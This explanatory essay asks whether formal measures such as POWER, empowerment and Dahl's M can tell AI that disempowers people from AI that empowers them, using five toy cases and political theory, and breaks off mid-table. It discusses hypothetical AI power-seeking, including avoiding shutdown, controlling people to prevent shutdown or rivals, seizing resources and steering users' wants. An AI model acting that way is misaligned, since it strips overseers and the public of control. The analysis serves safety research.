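# Telling AI power that disempowers people from AI power that empowers them: formal measures and political theory

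## The question, the formal tools and five test cases

In research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), power usually means the ability to bring about a wide range of results. Money, computing hardware, legal authority and officials' trust all add to it. Much of this research concerns AI systems that might gather these things for themselves, leaving people with little control over their own lives or the direction of society. Researchers call this loss of control disempowerment.

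The question is whether a formal measure can tell an AI whose power comes at people's expense from an AI whose power adds to theirs. Reinforcement learning and political theory both bear on it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns to act by receiving rewards, has supplied numerical measures of what an agent can do. One is POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do on average across many different goals. Another is empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its future. Political theorists have worked on power for much longer, mostly without numbers. They separate the ability to act (power-to) from control over what someone else does or can achieve (power-over), and they disagree about how to treat power that its holder never uses.

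Measuring an AI's power does not show whether people end up with less power, the same amount, or more. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that writers on AI takeover have mostly tried to show that AI systems might seize vast power, and have paid much less attention to whether people would lose power as a result. In Bales's example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, but so can the patients who recover. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that a leading theorem on power-seeking treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which would also be useful to an agent with a selfless desire to benefit humanity. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions: AI must enable some actor to acquire power, the actor must then use it to disempower a majority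 of people, and the result must become entrenched. Showing that an AI gained power is therefore not enough to meet their definition.

### Counting how much people use AI

An obvious alternative is to look at how far AI has spread. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could slowly become powerless. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government, it weakens voting, consumer choice and the other means by which people keep those systems in line with what they want. They proposed tracking figures such as AI's share of gross domestic product and its share of corporate decisions. A website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society for the same purpose. *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves open how to tell AI that augments human influence from AI that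 displaces it.

A LessWrong post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many of these proposals do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everybody used AI to write all of their code, adoption in programming would be 100 per cent, but programmers would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many would welcome the help. The post recommends reading adoption figures alongside other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in the sector. It also suggests a direct test for one bad sign, a human overseer who approves whatever the AI decides. The test is to send the overseer some examples that should be flagged and check whether the overseer flags them.

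Adoption statistics can also understate how much AI disempowers people. If AI-run competitors drive a shopkeeper out of business, the shopkeeper may never have used an AI and so would appear unaffected in those statistics.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment itself in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. They rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, take over the user's value judgments, or make the user act against their own values. The most common severe problem, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They deliberately exclude some losses from their definition of disempowerment, such as when a navigator forgets how to steer by the stars but gains satellite positioning.

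Their measure differs from those used in reinforcement learning, however, because it concerns what happens to people, not what they are able to do. Suppose someone lets an AI draft a letter to the council and sends it even though it misstates their view. Under this definition, they are disempowered, although they are as able as before to write a better letter.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start from collective decisions. They note that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making, and propose measuring it by which coalitions can settle a decision, how small those coalitions can be, and how many of their members are human. Measured erosion can therefore stay low while AI use is high. If a committee drafts everything with AI but still does all the voting, the coalitions that can settle a decision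 haven't changed.

The forum post also recommends trying formal notions such as POWER, but cautions about what they leave out. If an AI gives someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons, that person gains very little, yet a measure based only on what the buttons could do would record an enormous gain. Partly for this reason, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) includes in its metric what people know about the AI's actions and what they expect of others.

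### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. Suppose a traveller is either at the station or at home. At the station, the traveller can wait or try for a seat on the next bus home. Trying works with probability 0.8, and otherwise the traveller stays at the station. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the number of full buses that have already gone by makes no difference.

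The reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to what happens, here 1 for arriving home and 0 for everything else. A second traveller at the same station, who would rather stay and meet a friend, has a different reward function but faces the same states, actions and probabilities. Separating the goal from the situation helps us measure power, because we can then ask how well the same situation would serve people with quite different aims.

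A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or mix of actions, in each state. "Always try for the bus" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin before each bus".

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts for 0.9 of its size, and one that comes two steps later for 0.81. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The factor can also be read as the probability that the process continues to the next step, so a factor of 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance that it ends there.

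The value function gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that an agent following a certain policy can expect from there on. If the traveller always tries for the bus, let V be the value of being at the station. The traveller gets the reward of 1 immediately with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2, the traveller is back at the station one step later, where the value is again V, discounted by 0.9. So V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.98. The coin-tossing policy gives about 0.87, and always waiting gives 0. The highest value under any policy, here 0.98, is called the optimal value. It is what the traveller could expect to get, regardless of what they actually do, so it is a natural starting point for a measure of ability.

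### More than one agent

In an MDP, the agent's environment may be unpredictable, but it does not respond to anyone's plans. When a second agent acts in the same world, the model becomes a game. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do. Ding stresses that each agent's return therefore depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own.

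Two people stand on opposite sides of a door that opens only if the first pushes while the second lets go. If the second person's policy is to let go seven times in ten, the first person's push works with probability 0.7. If that policy changes to never letting go, pushing never works, even though the door and the first person's strength have not changed. In general, Murphy calculates the effects of one agent's actions by averaging over what the other agents would do under their policies. This complicates the study of human power, because the claim "the person can reach this outcome" is neither true nor false without an assumption about the AI's policy, and different measures make different assumptions.

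In some games the players' interests are completely opposed. Two heirs who divide ten coins play a constant-sum game, because their shares always add up to ten. When the constant total is zero, as in a bet where one player pays the other a coin, the game is zero-sum. A two-player zero-sum game has a minimax solution, in which each player picks the policy with the best worst-case result. Most games are not constant-sum. In Murphy's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who betray each other score −3 each, and two who stay silent score −1 each. The totals are −6 and −2, so both prisoners do better if both stay silent than if both betray.

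Bales has a good reason to avoid calling power "zero-sum", which would mean that people lose whatever power an AI gains. The word describes rewards in a game, which come as numbers that can be added up. Power doesn't come as numbers, so anyone who says that a gain and a loss of power cancel out must first show that the two have a common measure.

### Information in bits

Empowerment and related measures use two quantities from information theory. The first, entropy, measures how uncertain a result is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw among four equally likely cards has 2 bits, and a result known in advance has 0. In general, the entropy of a quantity X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over its possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each.

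Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is the entropy of the second minus the entropy that remains once the first is known: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). Let X be the position of a light switch that someone puts in the up and down positions equally often, and Y the state of the lamp. If the lamp always follows the switch, knowing the position removes all uncertainty about the lamp, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire is cut and the lamp flickers on its own, the mutual information is 0. If the lamp follows the switch nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

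A switch wired backwards, so that "up" turns the lamp off, also carries a full bit. The quantity measures whether the switch makes a difference, not whether anyone likes the difference or knows how the switch is wired.

### Five cases on one model

These tools allow a controlled comparison, using one person and one AI. The person's affairs can turn out in four ways, outcomes 1 to 4. Alone, the person can bring about only outcome 1 or outcome 2, with one action for each. The person chooses once, every action is certain to work, and at the start the person is equally likely to want any of the four outcomes. The AI has its own affairs, such as how it runs its computers, which can also turn out in four ways. At first it can bring about only one of them.

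In every case, the AI then gains power and can now bring about four outcomes in its own affairs instead of one. The cases differ only in how this affects the person.

| Case | What the AI does | Outcomes open to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Gives the person a machine that reaches all four outcomes and that the AI cannot override | All four |
| Rival | Takes resources that the person needed for outcome 2 | Outcome 1 only |
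| Gatekeeper | Decides which two of the four outcomes to offer, and the person picks one of them | Two, of the AI's choosing |
| Persuader | Leaves all four outcomes open, but brings the person to want outcome 1 | All four |
| Guardian | Delivers whichever of the four the person asks for, but could refuse, and outcome 1 would then follow by default | All four if the AI complies, outcome 1 if it refuses |

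A measure that considered only the AI itself would give the same result in all five cases. Adoption would be a worse measure, because usage is lowest in the case where the person's loss is clearest. The person relies on something the AI provides in four of the cases, but need not deal with the AI when it is a rival.

A successful measure should show that the toolmaker gives the person a secure gain, from two outcomes to four, and that the rival causes a loss, from two outcomes to one. Most measures that take any account of the person's options should pass both tests, and a measure that fails either is probably not worth pursuing.

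The gatekeeper case is harder because the person has two options both before and after, so a bare count shows no change even though the AI now influences the result. Suppose the person prefers the outcomes in numbered order, with 1 best and 4 worst, and the AI's goal is outcome 3. The AI offers 3 and 4, and the person freely picks 3. A successful measure would capture both the person's choice within the pair and the AI's control over which pair is offered. Moon and Boudreaux treat this kind of agenda control as a separate pathway from the removal of human decision-makers. However, a person who wants outcome 3 could never have had it alone, and might get it if the gatekeeper offers it. People who design measures seem to have less clear intuitions about whether this person gains or loses power than they do about the rival's case. Using a single number requires setting a rate at which the new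 possibility offsets the lost control.

Counting options gives the same result for the persuader as for the toolmaker. A measure of how well the person can satisfy their present wants gives a perfect score, since the person wants outcome 1 and can have it. A successful measure would show both that the person's options have widened and that the AI has steered their choice. Satisfaction will not reveal the steering. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential at a higher rate than the baseline.

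One possible solution is to judge the person by what they wanted before they met the AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this for a person with an AI adviser. It compares what the advised person attains with what the original person could have attained alone, scoring both by the original wants. It leaves the case in which the adviser changes those wants to future work. The drawback of this approach is that people also change their minds for good reasons. If the AI had truthfully told the person that outcomes 2, 3 and 4 were poisonous, a measure based on their original wants could count the resulting choice of outcome 1 as a loss.

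The guardian and the toolmaker both deliver whatever the person asks for, so no record of past deliveries can distinguish them. The difference is that the guardian, by refusing, could leave the person with only one outcome, fewer than the two they could achieve alone. A successful measure would therefore have to capture both a gain in what the person gets and a loss in what they can count on.

How much weight the loss deserves is disputed. Bales, drawing on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, allows that an AI with illegitimate power over people may dominate them merely by being able to control what they do, even if it never does so. Stead and Hobbs hold that power derived from AI has to be exercised against others before it causes harm. If the guardian answers to nobody, something bad has already happened to the person under it by Pettit's standard, but not yet by Stead and Hobbs's.

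## Power to act and power over others

Political scientists were measuring power over people decades before anyone defined POWER or empowerment. In the best-known measure, from Robert Dahl's 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, an actor A has power over another actor B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Suppose a bystander on an American street corner commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but the bystander has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn left where it normally goes straight does have power over the drivers.

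To put a number on this, Dahl compared two probabilities. Let w be something A might do and x a response from B. Then

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w),

where the vertical bar means "given that" and M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks Jones to read it, the chance stays the same, so M = 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M can also be negative. If a father's request to stay at home and mow the lawn always sends his son off swimming, and the son would otherwise have stayed at home, M is −1.

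A difference in probabilities is not enough to show power, so Dahl also required that A's act come before B's response and that the two be connected. A company president whose senior staff comply with every new policy may seem to control them, even if the head of sales suggested each policy to the president first. Dahl met a similar problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence. They had no record of what the senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. A "chameleon" who guessed which way the majority would go, and always voted with it, would have ranked near the top without influencing anybody. In the same way, if people nearly always do what an AI adviser recommends, it may be controlling them, or it may just be good at predicting what they were going to do.

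Dahl also had doubts about comparing different actors' power. Actors differ in M, in how many people they affect, and in what they can get those people to do, and Dahl found no satisfying way to combine these into one scale. Swaying 49 undergraduates on a question of education policy is not equivalent to swaying 49 senators. We therefore can't tell from M whether an AI that slightly shifts a million people's choices has more power than one that fully controls a single official.

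M also fails to distinguish the toolmaker from the rival. Suppose a person who wants an unavailable outcome tosses a coin to choose between the available ones. Alone, the person brings about outcome 1 with probability 0.5. A quarter of the time they want outcome 1, and another quarter of the time they want outcome 3 or 4 and the coin selects outcome 1. Once the rival has taken the resources for outcome 2, the probability of outcome 1 is 1, so M is 0.5. The toolmaker's machine raises the probability of outcome 3 from 0 to 0.25, so M is 0.25. In both cases the person does something they would not otherwise have done, although the rival removed an option and the toolmaker added two. The sign of M does not distinguish the cases either, because it depends on which response we choose as x. For the toolmaker and outcome 1, M is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

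The rival wanted the resources and had no interest in what the person did next, so one might object that it has no power over the person. Dahl wrote that M does not depend on what A intends. But Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that "getting" someone to do something implies a purpose, as when a parent gets a son to have a haircut. On this reading, Dahl's verbal definition does not cover the rival, even though the rival halved the person's options and M is well above zero. So either power-over includes unintended side effects, or people can lose a great deal without anyone having power over them.

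### What power costs each side

In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, the economist Harsanyi (1962) objected that a measure of power should include more than changes in B's behaviour. It should also include what A gives up to acquire and use the power, and what B would lose by refusing, which Harsanyi called the strength of A's power.

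Suppose a second teacher achieves the same change in probability by spending the whole holiday at Jones's side, and a third does so by offering him a bar of chocolate. M is 0.98 for all three teachers. But the second teacher gives up a holiday, while a threat takes Dahl almost no effort, and he could make it to every student in the class. Jones would lose very little by turning down the chocolate, but would fail a course if he defied Dahl. Harsanyi developed a separate measure, based on bargaining theory, for situations in which each side can put pressure on the other.

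Baldwin notes that Dahl, in *Who Governs?*, his 1961 study of politics in New Haven, made a point of calling this work a highly important addition.

Costs would matter for AI. An AI that can override one person with few resources can probably override many, and a business that has come to depend on an AI for its accounts would find it expensive to reject the AI's terms. Yet counting costs doesn't separate threats from offers. Refusing costs B $100 whether A threatens to fine B $100 for refusing or offers B $100 for agreeing, since in the second case B forgoes the money. To tell the two apart, we have to compare B's position with what it would have been without A, because only the threat can leave B worse off than that.

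### Power to act, alone and with others

Other theorists start from what a person is able to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) recounts, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin noted that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able". For Pitkin, power is whatever makes somebody able to do something. Peter Morriss, who also defends this view, treats power as a disposition. A person can have the power to sell their house without ever selling it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

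*Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) offers a convenient test for power of this sort, which is whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. The person passes this test for more outcomes with the toolmaker's machine and for fewer once the rival has acted. The test distinguishes the two cases, which M did not, because it concerns what the person can get rather than how much their behaviour changes.

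The test also helps tell power from luck. *Power and luck* (2012) discusses the work of the political theorist Brian Barry, who defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires. If an AI always delivers outcome 3 and the person happens to want outcome 3, the person is lucky rather than powerful, because they would have got outcome 3 even if they had wanted outcome 1.

The case is less clear when an AI works out what a person wants and supplies it unasked. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen carry out his wishes before he has said a word. Barry distinguished people who exercise power from people who passively benefit from what others do, which suggests that the godfather, insofar as he does nothing, is merely lucky. Abizadeh replies that the godfather is more powerful than a mafioso who has to plead and bribe, because the godfather doesn't have to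 do anything. This seems like common sense, since we don't usually think rulers lose power by having attentive servants. But if Abizadeh is right, an AI that met everyone's wishes unasked would count as empowering them, however little they did for themselves.

A person's abilities also depend on whether they can work with others. The philosopher Amy Allen, in *Rethinking Power* (1998), argued that feminist accounts of power had focused one-sidedly on either domination or empowerment. Allen's account includes power-with, the ability to act together for shared ends. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, which adopts Allen's scheme, treats power-over, power-to and power-with as facets of power that presuppose one another.

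Measuring one person at a time can easily miss power-with. For example, ten tenants could defeat a rent increase if they all refused to pay it. The landlord's AI offers each of them a small private discount for not joining the others, and all ten accept. Each tenant now has a little more money and can do slightly more alone, so adding up their individual abilities would show a gain, even though together they can no longer stop the increase.

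### Is power over people just another ability?

Theorists disagree about how power-over and power-to are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen and, in his later work, the political theorist Steven Lukes treat power-over as a kind of power-to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two are fundamentally different concepts.

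The argument for treating power-over as a kind of power-to is that whatever A can get B to do is something A can bring about, and so is one of A's abilities. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* is similarly inclusive, defining power in relation to outcomes and counting the shaping of social relations among them.

Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that power-to and power-over are aspects of a single concept of social power, and that both refer to social relations. People who separate the concepts usually say that power-over is a relation between people, whereas power-to belongs to one person. But in an example from Abizadeh, even someone's power to lift a boulder depends partly on other people being disposed not to stop them, perhaps because the boulder is on the lifter's own land. *Conversation analysis and power* quotes Pansardi as saying that both aspects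 involve changing somebody else's incentives and obtaining a particular outcome.

Defenders of the separation between power to and power over can accept that our abilities depend heavily on other people and still deny that this is part of what "ability" means. A castaway can build a hut without changing anyone else's incentives. A shopper who pays the marked price does change the shopkeeper's incentives, but it would be odd to say that the shopper has power over the shopkeeper. In 1974 Lukes rejected the definition of power as power-to, arguing that it obscures the conflict involved when people exercise power over others, though he later changed his mind.

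The dispute over whether power-over is a kind of power-to makes less difference to measurement than one might expect. Suppose one AI can run its computers in four ways and another can put a person into any of four jobs, so each can bring about four outcomes. If power-over is a kind of power-to, a count of outcomes includes the second AI's control over the person but doesn't distinguish it from the first AI's control over its computers. If the concepts are separate, the count leaves out control over the person. Either way, measuring power over the person requires information about the person as well as the AI.

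### The argument that an AI's gain is people's loss

Bales examines a short argument that would make this unnecessary:

1. Power has a dual nature: whenever one party gains it, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So others will lose power, and people will plausibly be among them.

Bales accepts that if AI systems gained power on a wide scale, humans would probably be among those who lost it, though strictly the losers might all be animals. The more serious problem is that "power" means different things in different premises.

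The first premise is true of domination, Bales's term for illegitimate power over someone, because an AI cannot dominate unless somebody is dominated. But the premise is false of the power to act. When the toolmaker gives the person its machine, both can do more than before.

The second premise relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some things, such as money, are useful for many different goals, so AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek them. Bales points out that this is fundamentally a thesis about power-to. It implies that an AI has a reason to want to be able to achieve things, whether or not that involves controlling anyone. With the two meanings written out, the premises are that domination always has a victim and that AI systems will become able to do many things. It does not follow from these that people will lose power.

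Power over people does not always disempower them, as an example that Bales takes from Allen shows. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for the sake of their skills, careers and wellbeing. The players do many things they would not otherwise do, so M is high, but the coach does not disempower them. Bales's claim, made at one point, that power-over in general has a dual nature is therefore too strong. Lukes originally included harm to B's interests in the definition of power. Baldwin reports that Lukes withdrew this in 2005, giving seat belts, teaching and parenting as examples of power that can benefit the people under it.

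Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power over someone illegitimate. Allen's work suggests two possible answers, that A dominates B unless A exercises the power for B's benefit, or that A dominates B only if B ends up worse off. Suppose an AI pays people well to do work it needs for its own purposes. This is domination on the first answer, because the AI isn't acting for the workers' sake, but not on the second, because they benefit. Bales would call it domination, while allowing that the benefits may outweigh the harm. The choice matters for anyone designing a measure, because data on how the workers fare might show whether they benefit but not why the AI pays them.

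### Three ways for people to lose power

The short argument fails, but AI systems might still disempower people in some less automatic way. Bales considers three forms this could take: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build good lives, including their ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and do things they find meaningful. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

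Someone can suffer one of these without the others. A well-fed person whose AI master rarely interferes in their life is dominated but hardly incapacitated. Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense applies to humanity as a whole, so it wouldn't occur if a single human dictator made all the important decisions, even though nearly everyone would have lost their say.

Bales sees two reasons why an AI that wanted power-to might also seek power over people: it could use their labour, and it could stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. A weak AI, however, could not control people, and a very strong one might have little reason to, because it might have nothing to gain from their labour and nothing to fear from their resistance. The argument therefore works best for AIs of intermediate capability, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. If AI capabilities grow fairly continuously,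 they should pass through this zone, though the resulting control might be temporary. But the zone may not exist, because any AI able to control people might already be able to do without them.

An AI in the middle range might also find trade more attractive than force. People would probably resist an attempt to control them, using whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if there were several powerful AIs, some of the others might side with them. Hiring people would avoid these risks, and people who profit from trade have less reason to attack their trading partner. Trade could still disempower people, since critics accuse trade institutions of serving as instruments of power over poorer countries. But anyone who predicts disempowerment has to explain how the economic relationship would cause it.

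People can also lose power through the way an AI increases its power-to, even if it controls nobody. If the AI invents a better mining technology, there may be more metal for everyone, but if it steals metal or buys up a limited supply, other people have less. The rival AI takes resources in this way, so the person loses outcome 2 even if the AI never takes them into account.

Alternatively, people could lose power through what the AI does with its abilities. It might use them to gain control over people after all, or change the world in ways that make human life harder. Bales cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that a person who plants trees or poisons a forest decides what later generations can do. An AI that altered the environment to suit its machines could have a similar effect. This kind of harm doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because the AI could cause it even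 if people were neither a threat nor useful to it.

How much people would lose depends largely on what Bales, following other writers, calls the scope of the AI's goals. An AI whose goal is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources. An AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, could always use more resources. Bales thinks it an open question whether AI systems will have such broad goals, and regards the case for radical disempowerment as speculative. Even AIs with modest goals, however, could use up what people need if there were enough of them.

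In Bales's oddest scenario, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People might live as well as they do now, with no AI telling them what to do, but they would have no say in most of what happened afterwards. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves it somewhat open whether it is also disempowerment, since that depends partly on whether it would be bad. None of the five test cases could show this loss, because the person's four outcomes all concern their own affairs.

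## Power as the average ability to reach goals

If power is power-to, a person's power depends on what they could get if they wanted it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines a measure of this, called POWER, and proves that, in a certain sense, for most goals, agents tend to seek POWER. People who expect AI systems to disempower humanity often cite this theorem, so it matters whether it implies anything about people's power.

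### From value to POWER

Turner and colleagues start with the optimal value of a state s, V*(s, γ), where γ is the discount factor. This value measures how well s serves one goal, represented by a reward function R. To cover many goals, they average the optimal value over a probability distribution of reward functions.

Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total of 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99, although it is no more capable. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the present reward and rescale the result:

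POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E means the average over reward functions. After the subtraction, only rewards from the next step onwards remain. They have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

In the test cases the person chooses once. If outcomes then last forever, an outcome with reward r is worth γr/(1 − γ) after the subtraction, and rescaling turns this back into r. POWER is then the average reward of the best available outcome, whatever the discount factor.

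Now let each outcome's reward be an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With k outcomes available, the chance that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so the largest of them is on average

∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

POWER is therefore 1/2 with one outcome, 2/3 with two and 4/5 with four.

An agent with only one possible outcome has no choice, but it still scores 1/2 because a random outcome suits a random goal moderately well. Under Barry's distinction this is luck, so only the part of POWER above 1/2 reflects control. Each extra outcome also adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6, and the third and fourth together add only 2/15.

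POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can give strange results. Some policy would have a reader of their paper pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. For agents with limited knowledge, they offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the optimal one.

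This variant matters for the toolmaker. Suppose the machine has four buttons and nobody tells the person what they do. Pressing one at random is worth 1/2 on average, while the person's two old methods are worth 2/3. The person does better with the old methods, so they gain nothing from the machine until they learn what the buttons do.

### What "tend to" means

POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the distribution gives all its probability to the goal of being shut down, an agent has the most POWER when it is shut down. Turner and colleagues wanted to compare the POWER of states without relying on one distribution, so they examined what happens when the same rewards are assigned to different states.

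Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. Suppose death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Pac-Man then does best to go left. But these three numbers can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and death is worth the most in only two of them. In the other four, he does best to go right.

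The general theorem uses the same kind of counting. One state has at least as many options as another if its possible futures contain a copy of the other's, perhaps with different states in the same pattern. For any distribution of goals, among all the versions produced by swapping rewards between states, at least as many give more POWER to the first state as to the second.

Turner and colleagues prove a similar result about behaviour. They compare two actions, where the first leads to a region that contains a copy of the region the second leads to, and the agent has no other way into either. The first action keeps more options open, and it is optimal in at least as many versions as the second. A shut-down agent can only remain shut down, so agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

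"Tend to" therefore refers to a count of versions, each counted once. It is not a forecast of what any real agent will do, and Turner and colleagues note that some versions may be more likely than others in practice.

An agent can do worse by seeking POWER, so the theorem is not true by definition, even though POWER is the ability to reach goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which it can reach three final outcomes, and a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of them. For most goals the state with more POWER is a detour, and with random rewards the agent should go there only one time in three.

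The original theorem applies only to agents that act optimally, which few real systems do. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It applies to a decision-making process that has a setting, such as the reward function its designers train it on. The process is retargetable from death to fruit if every setting that leads to death can be rearranged to lead to fruit instead. If each setting that leads to death has n rearrangements of its own that lead to fruit, then at least n times as many settings lead to fruit as to death. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

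Many processes meet this condition, including one that picks an outcome at random, but an agent that always walks into the ghost does not. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are more retargetable. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so placing a reward in another room can't train it to go there. A method that explores the whole level can learn to go wherever the rewards are.

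The test cases fit this pattern. The AI begins with one possible outcome in its own affairs and can gain three more. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the best outcome is a new one. By this count, the AI tends to pursue the gain, by three to one. The calculation is the same whether the AI gains these outcomes by making tools or by taking resources, because it does not include the person.

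### The toolmaker and the rival

The AI's POWER rises from 1/2 to 4/5 in both cases, so a definition of power-seeking based only on the AI cannot distinguish them, but applying the same formula to the person can.

| Case | AI's POWER | Person's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | 1/2 → 4/5 | 2/3 → 4/5 |
| Rival | 1/2 → 4/5 | 2/3 → 1/2 |

The rival leaves the person with the same POWER as an agent that has been shut down. These calculations are simple because the AI's later behaviour makes no difference. It cannot override the machine, and the resources are already gone. If the AI could still affect what the person's actions achieve, we would have to assume a policy for it before calculating the person's POWER.

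Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower others. They conjecture that agents that care about the long run will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else, but their theorems do not establish this. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) argues informally that because resources are limited, an AI with a badly specified objective will compete with people for them. This argument fits the rival but not the toolmaker, whose gain uses up nothing that the person needs.

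An older model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015 and examined in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), includes the resources explicitly. It divides the universe into regions, one of which could be where humans live. An agent values the state of each region separately and can move resources between regions. If it doesn't care about a region, can extract at least as many resources there as it uses in doing so, and could use them to do better elsewhere, its best strategies all involve extracting resources from that region. The same is true if what happens in the region matters to it by at most some amount c and the gain elsewhere exceeds c. So if the resources for the person's outcome 2 are worth 0.3 to the rival, and nothing that happens to the person matters to the rival by more than 0.1, the rival will take those resources.

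Unlike the theorems about POWER, this result allows for someone to end up worse off. But Thorstad finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat humanity badly, and compares this to grinding coffee beans every morning without concern for the beans. The model gives no reason to expect designers to assign the human region a low weight. If they assigned it a high one, the same theorems would imply that the agent moves resources into the human region. The loss comes from how little the AI cares about people, which the model assumes.

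### Comparing what agents can bring about

POWER requires an average over goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) avoids this by directly comparing what agents can bring about. In its model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

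Tarsney then considers a random agent, which maximises expected utility but whose goals are unknown to us. The probability distribution over its goals must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no goals, and give zero probability to complete indifference. For each precise definition of "wider range", Tarsney asks whether the agent would choose the more powerful of two situations under every such distribution.

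| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and more | More likely X than Y, but not certain |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's range, so X allows a small shift from any of them in any direction | Almost certainly X |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and more once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely X as Y, but not always more likely |
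| Permuted interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's range once we relabel the outcomes | More likely X than Y, but not certain |

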